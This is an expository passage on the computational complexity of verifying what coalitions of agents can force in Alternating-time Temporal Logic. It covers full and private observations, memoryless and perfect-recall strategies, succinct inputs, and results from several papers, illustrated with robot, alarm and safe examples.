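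In 2005, Jamroga and Dix drew attention to the case where the number of agents is part of the input. A one-step check on coalition A then has the form "is there a joint action of A such that, for all replies, the next state is in S?", which puts it in Σ₂P. The check is Σ₂P-complete because any question of the form "are there values for x₁ … xₙ that make formula φ true for all values of y₁ … yₙ?" can be translated into one. The translation creates one agent for each variable, lets each agent choose "true" or "false", and adds a rule that leads to a state "yes" if φ comes out true and to "no" otherwise. The x-agents can force "yes" exactly when the original question has the answer yes.

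Checks over many steps stay in Σ₂P as long as the formula is positive, meaning that "not" applies only to basic facts. A memoryless strategy is small because it assigns each agent one action per state, so one "there is" can cover the coalition's whole strategy and one "for all" can cover the replies.

Jamroga and Dix at first classified model checking for all of ATL as Σ₂P, but Laroussinie and colleagues found that Jamroga and Dix's algorithm handled negation incorrectly. When A cannot force an outcome, the others may have no single strategy that prevents it and may instead need a different response to each thing A might do, as in the carriage example. Checking the safety requirement ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm is therefore a Π₂P problem in this format. For formulas with unrestricted nesting and negation, Laroussinie and colleagues prove that model checking is Δ₃P-complete. The backward algorithm establishes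 the upper bound because it needs only polynomially many one-step checks, each of which a Σ₂P oracle can answer.

### One agent, some agents, all agents

The Σ₂P result applies to coalitions of any size facing any number of opponents. A single agent and the coalition of all agents are both easier to check in this format. We derived the following comparison ourselves, except for the results with a named source. It begins with one step from a given state, where each agent has a short list of actions.

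A single agent cannot force harm if the other agents have a harmless reply to each of its actions. A list of one such reply per action is therefore a certificate that the agent cannot force harm. If the agent has d actions, the list has d entries, and an algorithm can check it quickly, so the question "can this agent force harm?" is in coNP. The question is coNP-complete because deciding whether a Boolean formula is true under every assignment is a special case of it. In that case, the agent has a single action, the other agents choose the values of the variables, and the next state is harmful exactly when the formula is true.

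When the coalition includes every agent, no one is left to respond, so a single harmful joint action proves that harm is possible. The question is therefore in NP. Bulling and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete with a reduction in which the agents choose values for the variables of a formula.

A coalition of intermediate size has no known short certificate of either kind. In a system of 20 agents with two actions each, a coalition of ten has 1,024 joint actions, and the other ten agents have 1,024 possible replies. Proving that the coalition can force harm requires checking a joint action against every reply, while proving that it cannot requires finding a reply to every joint action, and each may need a different one.

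A program that tries every combination examines 1,048,576 of them, whatever the coalition. The complexity classes matter because verifiers have better tools, such as SAT solvers, which search for an assignment that makes a Boolean formula true and often succeed on very large formulas. Checking a single agent takes at most one SAT solver call per action, and checking all agents together takes only one call. For ten agents out of 20, no known method works in general with only a short series of calls.

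The complexity rises to Σ₂P only when there are many agents both inside and outside the coalition. If the coalition has at most c members, for some fixed c, it has at most dᶜ joint actions, and the argument for a single agent still works. If at most c agents are outside the coalition, a program can try all their replies, and the question stays in NP.

The same classes apply to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm, where the coalition can take any number of steps. For a single agent, a certificate of inability consists of a set of harmless states that includes the present one and, for each state in the set and each action of the agent, a reply by the other agents that keeps the system in the set. For agent 1 in the payment system, the set is {waiting}, and the other two agents reply to either of its actions by holding. For all agents together, a certificate of ability is a path to harm, which never needs to visit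 a state twice.

The single agent is easier to check than the coalition because its list of actions is short. An agent that sets 50 Boolean variables at once has 2⁵⁰ actions and can do whatever 50 allied agents with one variable each could do. If the designer describes those actions with a formula instead of listing them, checking this agent is as hard as checking the coalition.

The gap between checking one agent and checking several is different in alternating transition systems, the models for which Alur and colleagues first defined ATL. In these models, each action of an agent is a set of states, and the next state is the only one that all the chosen sets share. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that checking what a coalition can force in one step is NP-complete for these models, and that model checking ATL is Δ₂P-complete.

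A single agent can be checked in polynomial time, again by our own argument. A state can follow an agent's action if it belongs to that action's set and every other agent has at least one action whose set contains it. A program can test this separately for each state and each of the agent's actions. It cannot go through the joint actions of a large coalition in the same way, because there are exponentially many. For all agents together, it can again test each state separately, because a state can come next exactly when every agent has an action whose set contains it.

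### Programs instead of lists of states

All these formats list the states, which is impossible for most real systems. *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) gives the complexity of checking ATL when the input is a set of small programs. The programs are written in a simplified version of the language that designers use with MOCHA, a model checker for ATL. Each agent is a module that controls some Boolean variables and has a list of guarded commands. A guarded command is a condition followed by some assignments, for example "if x and y are both true, set x to false". At each step, every module picks one of its commands whose condition is true, and all modules update their variables at once.

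In this format, ATL model checking is EXPTIME-complete. Exponential time is enough because a verifier can write out the whole table and run the backward algorithm on it. With v variables, k modules and up to c commands per module, the table has at most 2ᵛ·cᵏ entries.

To prove that the problem is also EXPTIME-hard, van der Hoek and colleagues start from a game that was already known to be that hard. Two players each control some Boolean variables and take turns, and a player may change at most one of their own variables per turn. The first player whose move makes a given formula φ true wins. The translation uses one module for each player and a third that only keeps track of whose turn it is. Player 2 has a winning strategy exactly when this formula is true:

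⟨⟨2⟩⟩(¬φ U (φ ∧ turn))

The variable "turn" is true just after player 2 has moved, so the formula means that player 2 can make φ true before player 1 does.

The coalition in this formula is one agent, and it faces one opponent, since the third module never has a choice. The check is still hard because the system has so many states that winning may take exponentially many moves. Restricting the verifier to single agents therefore does not lower the complexity class, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the single-agent check. Asking only about "eventually" does not help either, because another module without choices can record whether player 1 has made φ true first, which turns the winning condition into the form ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F win. The corresponding inability property is equally hard, because an exponential-time algorithm can swap "yes" and "no".

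Checking every coalition is still in EXPTIME, because 2ᵏ exponential-time checks take exponential time in total. But the number of checks matters in practice.

Checking all the agents together is in a lower complexity class than checking one (PSPACE instead of EXPTIME), assuming the two classes differ, as most researchers believe. No agent is left to act against the group, so the check only has to determine whether some sequence of commands leads to harm. A program can search for such a sequence while storing only a few states at a time, which puts the problem in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-complete because guarded commands can simulate any computation that uses polynomial memory. For outcomes that should never happen, this check also covers every smaller coalition.

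Van der Hoek and colleagues also studied Coalition Logic, the part of ATL in which "next" is the only temporal operator. Checking it against guarded commands is PSPACE-complete. Their hardness proof again uses single-agent coalitions. Two agents take turns setting variables, and a formula with one coalition operator per turn states that the first agent can make a Boolean formula true at the end. The problem is this hard because operators can be nested to any depth. For a single, un-nested step from a given state, the complexity classes are the same for guarded commands as for rules for listed states: coNP for one agent, Σ₂P for some agents and NP for all.

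In other languages, even one step can be hard to compute. Alur and colleagues note that, for systems described with Boolean variables, computing Pre with just two players may require PSPACE or even NEXP.

These results are consistent because they measure the same task against inputs of different sizes. Jamroga warns that one complexity result is often not enough to understand how hard a problem is, and argues that researchers also need to measure how tools perform. MOCHA, for instance, stores whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams instead of listing the states one by one. These diagrams are a compressed form of Boolean formulas and can stay small even when the sets are huge.

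The table gives the complexity of deciding ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm when each agent has a short list of actions and sees the whole state. Private observations change the complexity, and can even lower it when the input is succinct (see "Agents with private observations and no memory").

| Input | One agent | Some agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table of transitions | Linear time | Linear time | Linear time |
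| Listed states, with rules for transitions | coNP-complete | Σ₂P-complete | NP-complete |
| Listed states, with actions as sets of next states | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Guarded commands | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

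## Agents with private observations and no memory

Few agents see the whole state of a system. A purchasing program sees its own inbox but not those of other programs, and a robot sees only what its sensors pick up. When observations are private, the backward algorithm can credit agents with strategies that they cannot carry out, so a verifier has to examine whole strategies. The agents considered here also have no memory. They act only on what they observe now, like a server program that handles each request afresh. (Memory changes the results again, as "Agents with private observations and memory" explains.)

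### Uniform strategies

Two states are indistinguishable to an agent if its observation is the same in both. The agent must then have the same available actions in both, because otherwise it could tell them apart by its options. A uniform memoryless strategy assigns one action to each observation. A joint strategy is uniform if every coalition member's strategy is uniform, so members agree on a plan beforehand but do not share what they see while carrying it out.

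Bulling and colleagues adapt the carriage example to this setting. Robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor, which is the same in positions 0 and 2. Robot 2 feels only its texture, which is the same in positions 0 and 1. When robot 1 saw everything, it could keep the carriage away from position 1 for ever by waiting in q0 and pushing in q2. That strategy is no longer uniform, because q0 and q2 now look the same to robot 1.

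No uniform strategy for robot 1 keeps the carriage out of position 1, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1 is now false in q0. If robot 1 waits whenever it sees the colour shared by positions 0 and 2, robot 2 can push twice and move the carriage from q0 to q2 and then to q1. If robot 1 pushes instead, robot 2 can wait, and the carriage goes straight from q0 to q1.

### Why the verifier cannot work backwards

The backward algorithm gives the wrong answer here. To check ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1, it starts with {q0, q2} and removes any state from which robot 1 cannot keep the carriage in that set for one more step. It keeps q0 because robot 1 can wait there, and q2 because robot 1 can push there. It then stops and returns true, meaning that robot 1 has the ability.

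The operation Pre picks an action for each state separately, but a choice in one state binds the agent in every state that looks the same. Some of those states may enter the calculation only many rounds later, when the action that suited the first state turns out to be wrong for them. A verifier therefore cannot assemble the strategy piece by piece. Jamroga and Dix (2006), in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ₂P-complete*, describe the standard method for checking ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ:

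1. Guess a uniform strategy for every member of A.
2. Delete all transitions that these strategies rule out.
3. Check that every remaining run satisfies φ.

With a full table of transitions, the second and third steps take polynomial time. The guess is the slow step, because an ordinary computer has to replace it with a search. An agent with 30 observations and two actions has 2³⁰ uniform strategies, more than a billion. For n states and k agents with d actions each, Jamroga gives the running time of exhaustive search as proportional to n·dᵏⁿ, with the number of states in the exponent, compared with n·dᵏ under full information.

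In practice, a program can skip much of the search. Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga (2014) note in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems* that two strategies are equivalent if they differ only in states that neither reaches. Their tool starts with an empty strategy and chooses an action only when the system can reach a state that needs one. In the worst case, it still has to try exponentially many strategies. Kurpiewski (2025) describes exact checking as intractable for many real applications. The section "Sound checks that avoid examining every coalition" covers the approximations researchers use instead.

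### One forgetful agent is enough to make the check hard

A uniform memoryless strategy is a short certificate of ability when the states are listed, so the question "can A force φ?" is in NP if φ contains no further coalition operators. The safety requirement ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm is then in coNP. Jamroga and Dix show that the ability question is also NP-hard by translating Boolean formulas into games between a verifier v and a refuter r. (This verifier is an agent in the game, not the person checking the system.)

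Take the formula (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃). The game has three moves:

1. The refuter picks one of the two clauses.
2. Agent v picks a literal from that clause, such as ¬x₁.
3. Agent v declares whether the variable in that literal is true or false, and wins if the declaration makes the literal true.

At the third move, v sees which variable it has to declare but not which clause the refuter picked. A uniform strategy therefore gives each variable one value. It wins against both of the refuter's choices exactly when those values make at least one literal in each clause true. In the example, v can declare x₁ and x₂ true, pick x₁ from the first clause and pick x₂ from the second. No uniform strategy wins the game for x₁ ∧ ¬x₁. An agent that remembered the clause would win that game by declaring x₁ true after the first clause and false after the second.

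The coalition in this proof is {v}, a single agent. Jamroga and Dix add that the problem stays NP-hard even if the system contains no other agent, but they do not give the construction. One possible construction has v satisfy the clauses one after another. If v makes its literal true, the system moves to the next clause, and it reaches the winning state after the last one. Because v forgets its earlier declarations, its strategy must still fix one value for each variable.

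Formulas with nested coalition operators and negation are harder to check. Jamroga and Dix prove that model checking ATL with these formulas is Δ₂P-complete on a full table. They had earlier classed it as NP-complete, after the same kind of mistake with negation as in the full-information case. The upper bound comes from a polynomial-time algorithm that evaluates the innermost formulas first and calls an NP oracle for each coalition operator in each state.

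The hardness proof uses a list of Boolean formulas, each of which may mention whether earlier formulas on the list are satisfiable. The question is whether the last one is satisfiable. The construction puts a copy of the clause game for each formula into one model. Whenever v relies on an earlier formula being satisfiable, the system moves to that formula's game, which v must then win. Whenever v relies on an earlier formula being unsatisfiable, the system first passes through a state labelled "neg". For the i-th formula on the list, the ATL formula is

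Φᵢ = ⟨⟨v⟩⟩(¬neg U (yes ∨ (neg ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬Φᵢ₋₁))).

Each formula after the first means that v can reach either a win or a "neg" state followed by a state where v cannot win the earlier game. The first formula omits the "neg" part. These formulas use only the coalition {v} and the empty coalition, so restricting the verifier to single agents does not lower the complexity class.

A memoryless agent acts like a team whose members cannot communicate. To show this precisely with an argument of our own, we replace an agent that has n observations with n agents, one for each observation. In every state, only the agent for the current observation has a real choice, and it sees only that it is its turn. The others have a single action that does nothing. A uniform joint strategy for the team is a list of n actions, just like a uniform strategy for the original agent, and it leads to the same runs. The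 transition table also stays the same size. Therefore, a single memoryless agent with many observations already presents the difficulty of coordinating a large coalition without communication.

Jamroga reports that when the states are listed but rules replace the table of transitions, model checking ATL is Δ₃P-complete whether or not agents see everything. Private observations do not raise the complexity class because the Σ₂P oracle that each coalition operator needs in this format can already guess a uniform strategy and check it against all replies. For turn-based systems, model checking takes polynomial time with full information but is Δ₂P-complete with private observations.

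### Whose uncertainty counts

If agents don't know which state the system is in, the ability question has at least two readings:

- **Objective semantics:** ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in state s if A has a uniform joint strategy whose outcomes from s all satisfy φ.
- **Subjective semantics:** ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in s if A has one uniform joint strategy whose outcomes all satisfy φ from s and from every state that some member cannot distinguish from s.

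The objective reading requires a strategy to work only from the actual state, even if no coalition member knows that it will, while the subjective reading requires every member to know that it will work. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) also defines a common-knowledge version. In this version, the strategy must also work from states reached through chains of uncertainty, as when one member cannot rule out a second state, and in that state another member could not rule out a third.

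The first two readings give different results in the carriage example. In q0, the two robots can keep the carriage away from position 1 by always waiting, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ¬pos1 is true under the objective reading. It is false under the subjective reading because robot 2 cannot rule out that the carriage is already in position 1.

Jamroga and Dix illustrate the subjective reading with two robots that play cards as a team. The deck is an ace, a king and a queen, and each robot sees only its own card. Robot a may swap its card for the one left in the deck. At the same time, robot b may change the rules so that the queen beats the ace. The team wins if a ends up with the better card.

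Suppose robot a holds the ace and robot b holds the queen. Then a cannot rule out that b has the king, and b cannot rule out that a has the king. A subjective strategy has to win on the actual deal and both alternatives, and "keep the card, leave the rules alone" does. Before the deal, however, no uniform strategy wins on all six possible deals, because when a holds the queen, it has to swap if b has the king and keep its card if b has the ace, but it cannot see which card b has.

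Subjective ability implies objective ability, since the actual state is always among those the members consider possible. Checking for objective inability is therefore more cautious, because passing the check rules out even a strategy that works by luck.

The objective check can be too cautious. Suppose a thief is at a safe whose keypad accepts one of 10,000 codes. Whatever the code is, one of the thief's uniform strategies enters it. Objectively, the thief can open the safe, so the objective check rejects any system whose only protection is a secret that an agent might guess. Subjectively, the thief cannot open it, because no single strategy works for every code that the thief considers possible.

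### A larger coalition can lose an ability

Under the subjective semantics, ability is no longer monotonic. An agent can have an ability that disappears when a second agent joins it, as in the following two-state system.

In the state "silent", agent 1 can press a mute button, which keeps an alarm silent, or do nothing, which sets the alarm off. In the state "ringing", the alarm rings forever, whatever the agents do. Agent 1 can tell the two states apart, but agent 2 cannot. Agent 2 has only one action, which has no effect.

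Suppose the alarm is silent. Agent 1 knows this and can keep it silent forever by pressing mute in every round, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G silent is true. But ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G silent is false, even though agent 2 does nothing to interfere, because the definition requires every member to know that the plan will work. Agent 2 cannot rule out "ringing", and no strategy succeeds from that state.

When agents see everything, a verifier can check only the largest group of suspects to determine whether any group could suppress the alarm. Here, agent 1 can suppress the alarm alone but {1,2} cannot, so checking only {1,2} would miss agent 1's ability.

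Under the objective semantics, the earlier proof of monotonicity still works, with the additional members following any uniform strategies. A single check on all the suspects together is therefore still sound and complete.

Changing the model avoids both problems for systems that depend on secrets. Pilecki and colleagues point out that an objective check can simulate a subjective one if the environment makes an extra first move to one of the states the coalition considers possible. We suggest fixing the possible first moves once, for all coalitions. In the keypad example, an outside agent would choose the code in the first step, and the verifier would check objective ability from before that choice. The thief then fails, because one strategy has to work for all 10,000 codes. A coalition that includes someone who can see the code succeeds, because that member's actions may depend on it. Adding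 members cannot remove the ability, so the verifier again needs to check only the largest group.

### When the system is a short description

With succinct input, private observations can lower the complexity class or raise it, depending on how many different observations each agent can have.

Jamroga reports that ATL model checking is PSPACE-complete when the input lists each agent's local states separately and each agent observes only its own. If agents observe the full system state instead, the problem is EXPTIME-complete for the same input format. Twenty agents with ten local states each can produce 10²⁰ system states. An agent that observed all of them could need a strategy with 10²⁰ entries, while a uniform strategy, which depends only on the agent's own local state, needs ten entries per agent, or 200 in total. A program can guess those 200 entries and then search the remaining runs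 in polynomial memory.

If an agent observes variables instead of a short list of local states, its strategy can again be an enormous table, since 50 Boolean variables give 2⁵⁰ possible observations. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) determines the complexity for this case. In the paper's format, Boolean formulas describe the initial states, the available actions and the transitions, and each agent sees its own variables and some of the environment's. The input languages of several model checkers, such as MCMAS, translate naturally into this format.

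They give these results for uniform memoryless strategies and coalitions of any size:

| Language | Full table, objective | Full table, subjective | Succinct, objective | Succinct, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step only (Coalition Logic) | P | Between NP and Δ₂P | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| ATL | Δ₂P | Δ₂P | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | PSPACE | PSPACE | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |

Each entry except the range in the first row means that the problem is complete for that class. The results for succinct ATL, succinct ATL* and subjective one-step properties are new. He and colleagues also study a version of Strategy Logic that can express what agents know. Checking it is PSPACE-complete on a full table and AEXP(poly)-complete on succinct input. AEXP(poly) covers problems that a program can solve in exponential time with polynomially many alternations between "there is" and "for all".

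When the model is given as a full table, checking ATL* is in a higher complexity class than checking ATL, unless the two classes are equal. He and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why MCMAS supports only ATL for these agents. When the input is succinct, the difference disappears. Writing out the model already takes exponential time, so the exponential time needed to handle a longer temporal formula does not move the problem to a higher class.

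The P^NEXP upper bound comes from the same guess-and-check method as before. A program writes out the whole model, which takes exponential time, and evaluates the formula from the inside out. For each coalition operator and each state, it queries an NP oracle to check whether a suitable uniform strategy exists. The queries are exponentially long, but the program needs only one round of them per operator. He and colleagues show that this procedure has the same power as polynomial time with a NEXP oracle.

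### Stages and challenges

The proof that the problem is also P^NEXP-hard starts from a Boolean formula Ψ with variables x₁ to x_w. For given values of these variables, Ψ is true if and only if there are functions f₁ to f_m, each depending only on a specified subset of the variables y₁ to yₙ, that make a simpler formula true for all values of y₁ to yₙ. Deciding whether such functions exist is a NEXP problem.

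Let b₁, …, b_w be the last assignment to x₁, …, x_w, in dictionary order with "false" before "true", that makes Ψ true. The problem is to decide whether b_w is true. Solving it takes a series of NEXP questions, one for each value. Once b₁ to bᵢ₋₁ are known, bᵢ is true exactly when some assignment with those values and xᵢ true makes Ψ true.

He and colleagues turn this into a game with one stage for each variable. The coalition consists of w agents that name values for the x-variables and m agents that play the functions. Its opponents are a challenger and n agents that choose the y-values. The game starts at stage w, and stage i works as follows:

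1. The coalition names a value for every x-variable, with xᵢ fixed as true. Its values for x₁ to xᵢ₋₁ are claims about b₁ to bᵢ₋₁. Its values for the later variables are its attempt to complete the assignment.
2. The challenger either tests this assignment or challenges one of the earlier claims.
3. In a test, the opponents choose the y-values. Each function agent sees the stage and the y-variables on which its function may depend, and answers "true" or "false". If the resulting formula is true, the system moves to a state labelled "yes". Otherwise it moves to a dead end.
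4. If the challenger disputes a claim that bⱼ is true, the game moves to stage j, and the coalition has to win from there.
5. If the challenger disputes a claim that bⱼ is false, the game passes through a state labelled "neg" on its way to stage j, and the coalition's claim holds up only if it could not win from there.

The third step depends on uniformity. A function agent has to choose its strategy before it knows the y-values, and its answer at a given stage can depend only on the variables it sees. Its strategy at that stage is therefore exactly a Boolean function of those variables. If the function agents could see all the y-variables, they could tailor their answers to every combination of values, and the question would be much easier.

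The ATL formula has almost the same shape as Jamroga and Dix's. It starts with φ₀, which is always true, and continues with

φₖ₊₁ = ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(¬neg U (yes ∨ (neg ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬φₖ))).

Each formula contains the previous one only once, so φ_w stays short. The proof then shows, stage by stage, that φ_w is true at the start of stage i exactly when bᵢ is true:

- If bᵢ is true, the coalition can make only correct claims and complete the assignment with values and functions that pass every test. Any challenge leads to an earlier stage, where the claim turns out to be correct.
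- If bᵢ is false and the coalition makes only correct claims, the challenger runs a test. No completion makes the formula true for all y-values, so the opponents can choose values that make it false.
- If the coalition claims that some bⱼ is true when it is false, the challenger sends the game to stage j, where the coalition cannot guarantee a win.
- If the coalition claims that some bⱼ is false when it is true, the challenger sends the game through "neg". The formula then requires that the coalition cannot win from stage j, but it can.

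At stage w, this answers the original question about b_w.

Checking a single agent is no easier than checking the coalition in this proof, even though the coalition has many members. Our own argument for this is that one agent without memory can play all the coalition's parts in turn. In a test, a small screen shows the agent the number of a function and the y-values on which that function may depend. The agent answers with one x-value, the system stores it where the agent cannot see it, and the screen moves on to the next function.

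Because the agent sees only the stage, the current question and the screen, its uniform strategies correspond one to one with those of the original coalition. Checking what one agent can force is therefore P^NEXP-complete too. This holds under both semantics, since the agent can recognise the start of each stage and so has no uncertainty there. (For the subjective version, the formula uses the agent itself in place of the empty coalition.)

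Work by He and colleagues corrects a 2015 paper by Huang, Chen and Su, which had classed succinct model checking of ATL and ATL* for these agents as NEXP-complete. They find errors in both the hardness proof and the membership proof. The hardness proof used a one-step property under the objective semantics, but checking such properties is only PSPACE-complete. The membership proof described a computation that takes exponential time with polynomially many alternations, which places the problem in AEXP(poly) but not necessarily in NEXP.

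Checking a formula with a single coalition operator and no nesting is NEXP-complete. The guess-and-check method gives the upper bound, and a game that consists only of a test gives the lower bound. Checking the safety requirement ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm is therefore complete for coNEXP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have NEXP-style certificates. P^NEXP is needed for formulas that combine several such questions, where the answer to one affects the next. Pilecki and colleagues think nested formulas have rather limited practical importance, because designers usually want to know whether some agents can bring about a fact, not whether they can give others an ability.

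### One step ahead

For properties that look one step ahead, the number of agents matters only under the subjective semantics. Under the objective semantics, each coalition member's action matters only in the actual state. Any such action can be part of a uniform strategy, so private observations have no effect and the full-information results apply.

Under the subjective reading, a single agent has to choose one action for all the states that look to it like the actual one. Apart from results with a named source, the rest of this comparison is our own reasoning. Given a full transition table, a program can check in polynomial time whether the agent has an action whose every transition, from each of these states, leads to the desired outcome. For nested formulas, the program repeats this test for each operator, starting with the innermost.

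With succinct input, the group may contain exponentially many states, but the program can check them one at a time, storing only the current action, state and reply of the other agents. It tests whether a state can occur by searching for a run that leads there, which also takes only polynomial memory. A nested operator repeats the procedure inside itself, so the memory grows with the length of the formula, not with the number of states. The problem is therefore in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, because van der Hoek and colleagues' hardness proof for one-step properties uses only single-agent coalitions that see everything.

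Larger coalitions are harder to check because their members' observations overlap. Agent 1's choice may have to work in a state where agent 2 sees something unexpected, agent 2's choice there may have to work in further states, and so on. He and colleagues take their NP lower bound for full tables from Jamroga's book, where the proof uses a coalition of three agents.

The proof again starts from a Boolean formula made of clauses. For each literal in each clause, the system has one state:

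- Agent 1 sees only the clause and names one of its literals.
- Agent 2 sees only the variable and names a truth value for it.
- Agent 3 sees no difference between these states and has no choice to make.

If agent 1 names a literal other than the one the state stands for, the next state is "yes". If it names the state's literal, the next state is "yes" only if agent 2's value makes that literal true. The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) gives four such states. The coalition succeeds in all of them if agent 1 always names x₂ and agent 2 declares x₂ true.

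In general, a joint strategy that works in every state exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Agent 2's strategy sets the values of the variables, and agent 1's strategy picks a true literal in each clause. Agent 3 does nothing, but including it changes the answer, as in the alarm example, because it cannot tell the states apart and the strategy must therefore work in all of them.

The hardness proof does not work for a coalition of two. Jamroga shows that one-step checks for up to two agents take polynomial time, so no other hardness proof can work either unless P = NP. These checks are fast because the overlaps cannot form long chains. A program first tries each pair of actions for what the two agents observe in the actual state. In every other state that matters, at least one of the two still has the same observation, so its action is already fixed. The program can then choose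 the other agent's action separately for each of its other observations, because these choices do not affect one another. On a full table, the complexity gap between single agents and coalitions therefore first appears with three members.

The same holds for succinct input. For two agents, an algorithm can go through the remaining observations one at a time using polynomial memory, so the problem stays in PSPACE. For three agents, Jamroga's construction works even when a short program describes a formula with exponentially many clauses, and deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NEXP-complete.

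He and colleagues adapt the game of stages and challenges to prove that the problem is P^NEXP-complete with nesting and coalitions of any size. In their version, the state already contains the y-values when the function agents answer. The agents that name the x-values cannot see the y-values, so under the subjective semantics the strategy has to succeed for every combination of them. The members' uncertainty therefore replaces the opponents' later choice from the longer game.

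The table gives the complexity of model checking with nested formulas under the subjective semantics:

| Properties | Input | One or two agents | Coalitions of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | Full table | P-complete | NP-hard and in Δ₂P |
| One step only | Succinct | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Any number of steps (ATL) | Full table | Δ₂P-complete | Δ₂P-complete |
| Any number of steps (ATL) | Succinct | P^NEXP-complete | P^NEXP-complete |

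## Agents with private observations and memory: decidable for one, undecidable for two

An agent that remembers its observations can do more than one that forgets them, but the guess-and-check method no longer works for it. A memoryless agent has finitely many uniform strategies, so a program can try them all. An agent with perfect recall has infinitely many, because histories can have any length. A different method always gives an answer for a single agent, but no method does for two agents that see different things.

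A perfect-recall strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action after any two histories that look the same to the agent. Two histories look the same if they have the same length and give the agent the same observation at every step, so agents can always count rounds. We assume the agents know the starting state, so the objective and subjective readings of ability agree in that state.

### One agent: a game on knowledge sets

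An agent that cannot see the state can still keep track of the set of states it considers possible, called its knowledge set. Suppose this set is K, the agent takes action a, and it then observes o. Its new knowledge set is

K′ = { s′ : s′ gives observation o, and action a can lead from some state in K to s′ }.

The agent can compute the knowledge set K′ from its past actions and observations. A verifier can therefore replace the original game with one whose positions are knowledge sets. In each round, the agent picks an action, the opponents pick one of the observations that could follow, and the rule gives the next set. The agent always knows its position in the new game, so the backward algorithm for agents that see everything also works here.

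Suppose a safe has three possible codes. An outside agent picks the code first. The thief then enters one code per round and sees only whether the door is open. If we label each closed state by its code, the thief's knowledge set is initially {1, 2, 3}. If the thief enters 1 and the door stays shut, the set shrinks to {2, 3}. If 2 fails as well, the set is {3}, and entering 3 opens the door.

The backward algorithm starts with {open}. It adds {1}, {2} and {3}, because entering the only possible code opens the door. It then adds the sets with two codes, since one attempt leads either to "open" or to a set already added, and finally {1, 2, 3}. The thief can therefore guarantee that the door opens. A thief without memory cannot, because it sees the same shut door after each failed attempt and so keeps entering the same code.

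The safe with 10,000 codes therefore passes the check against a thief without memory but fails it against a thief with memory, who needs at most 10,000 attempts. If the safe locks permanently after three wrong codes, the thief with memory has no winning strategy either.

Memory does not always help. In the carriage example, robot 1 cannot tell position 0 from position 2 and wants to keep the carriage out of position 1. Even if robot 1 knows that the carriage starts in position 0, pushing fails if robot 2 waits. If robot 1 waits instead, robot 2 may push, so robot 1 no longer knows whether the carriage is in position 0 or 2. Its next move can then fail either way, since pushing is unsafe from position 0 and waiting is unsafe from position 2. Robot 1 therefore cannot guarantee its goal even with perfect recall.

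*Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) proves that the method is correct for any goal whose fulfilment the agent can observe. The agent can follow a winning strategy for the game on knowledge sets by updating its knowledge set as it goes. Conversely, a strategy that fails in that game also fails on some run of the original system, because every state in a knowledge set is the end of some real run that fits the agent's observations.

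### The exponential cost

A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, more than a billion when n is 30. Often far fewer can occur as knowledge sets, because all the states in a knowledge set share the agent's latest observation. If 1,000 states fall into 200 groups of five that the agent cannot tell apart, each group has 31 non-empty subsets, and the game has at most 6,200 positions. An agent that can win from one knowledge set can also win from any smaller set inside it, because it then knows more. The algorithm by Chatterjee and colleagues therefore stores only the winning sets that are not contained in larger winning sets, which avoids listing every set.

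The exponential cost is unavoidable in the worst case, because deciding whether one agent with memory can force an outcome is EXPTIME-complete even when the input is a full table. The problem is NP-complete for an agent without memory. *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Chatterjee et al.) gives a detailed version of the hardness proof, which it credits to Reif (1984).

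The proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write one cell of a tape at a time. In an alternating Turing machine, two players with opposite aims take turns choosing the next step. Deciding whether the first player can make the machine accept its input is EXPTIME-hard, even if the machine uses only polynomially many cells.

The proof turns this contest into a game of polynomial size. The tape can have exponentially many contents, too many for the game's states to record, so the agent has to remember the tape and announce the symbol under the machine's head. At the start, the opponent secretly picks one cell. The system stores only that cell's number and content, and the agent loses if it ever misreports that cell. Because the agent doesn't know which cell the opponent picked, a winning strategy has to report every cell truthfully. The agent therefore has a winning strategy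 exactly when the first player can make the machine accept.

Reif's paper shows that games of this kind are complete for doubly exponential time when the input is succinct. The two results are consistent because n Boolean variables describe 2ⁿ states, which have 2 to the power 2ⁿ subsets.

These checks cover only outcomes that the agent can guarantee. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a game in which the opponent repeatedly picks one of two states that look alike to the agent. The agent reaches its target if its next action suits the hidden state, and otherwise the game returns to the start. Every strategy without randomness fails against some sequence of picks, but an agent that flips a coin each time reaches the target with probability 1. An agent can therefore pass an inability check and still have a strategy that causes the harm with probability 1. For outcomes of the form F harm, checking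 whether the agent has such a strategy is also EXPTIME-complete.

### Why knowledge sets fail for two agents

Suppose agents 1 and 2 form a coalition, and each sees something the other does not. They agree on their strategies beforehand, but agent 1 still doesn't know agent 2's next action, because it depends on what agent 2 has seen. Agent 1 therefore has to consider what agent 2 might have seen. Agent 2's strategy must in turn suit everything agent 1 might have seen and might believe about agent 2. A set of possible states does not capture these beliefs about beliefs.

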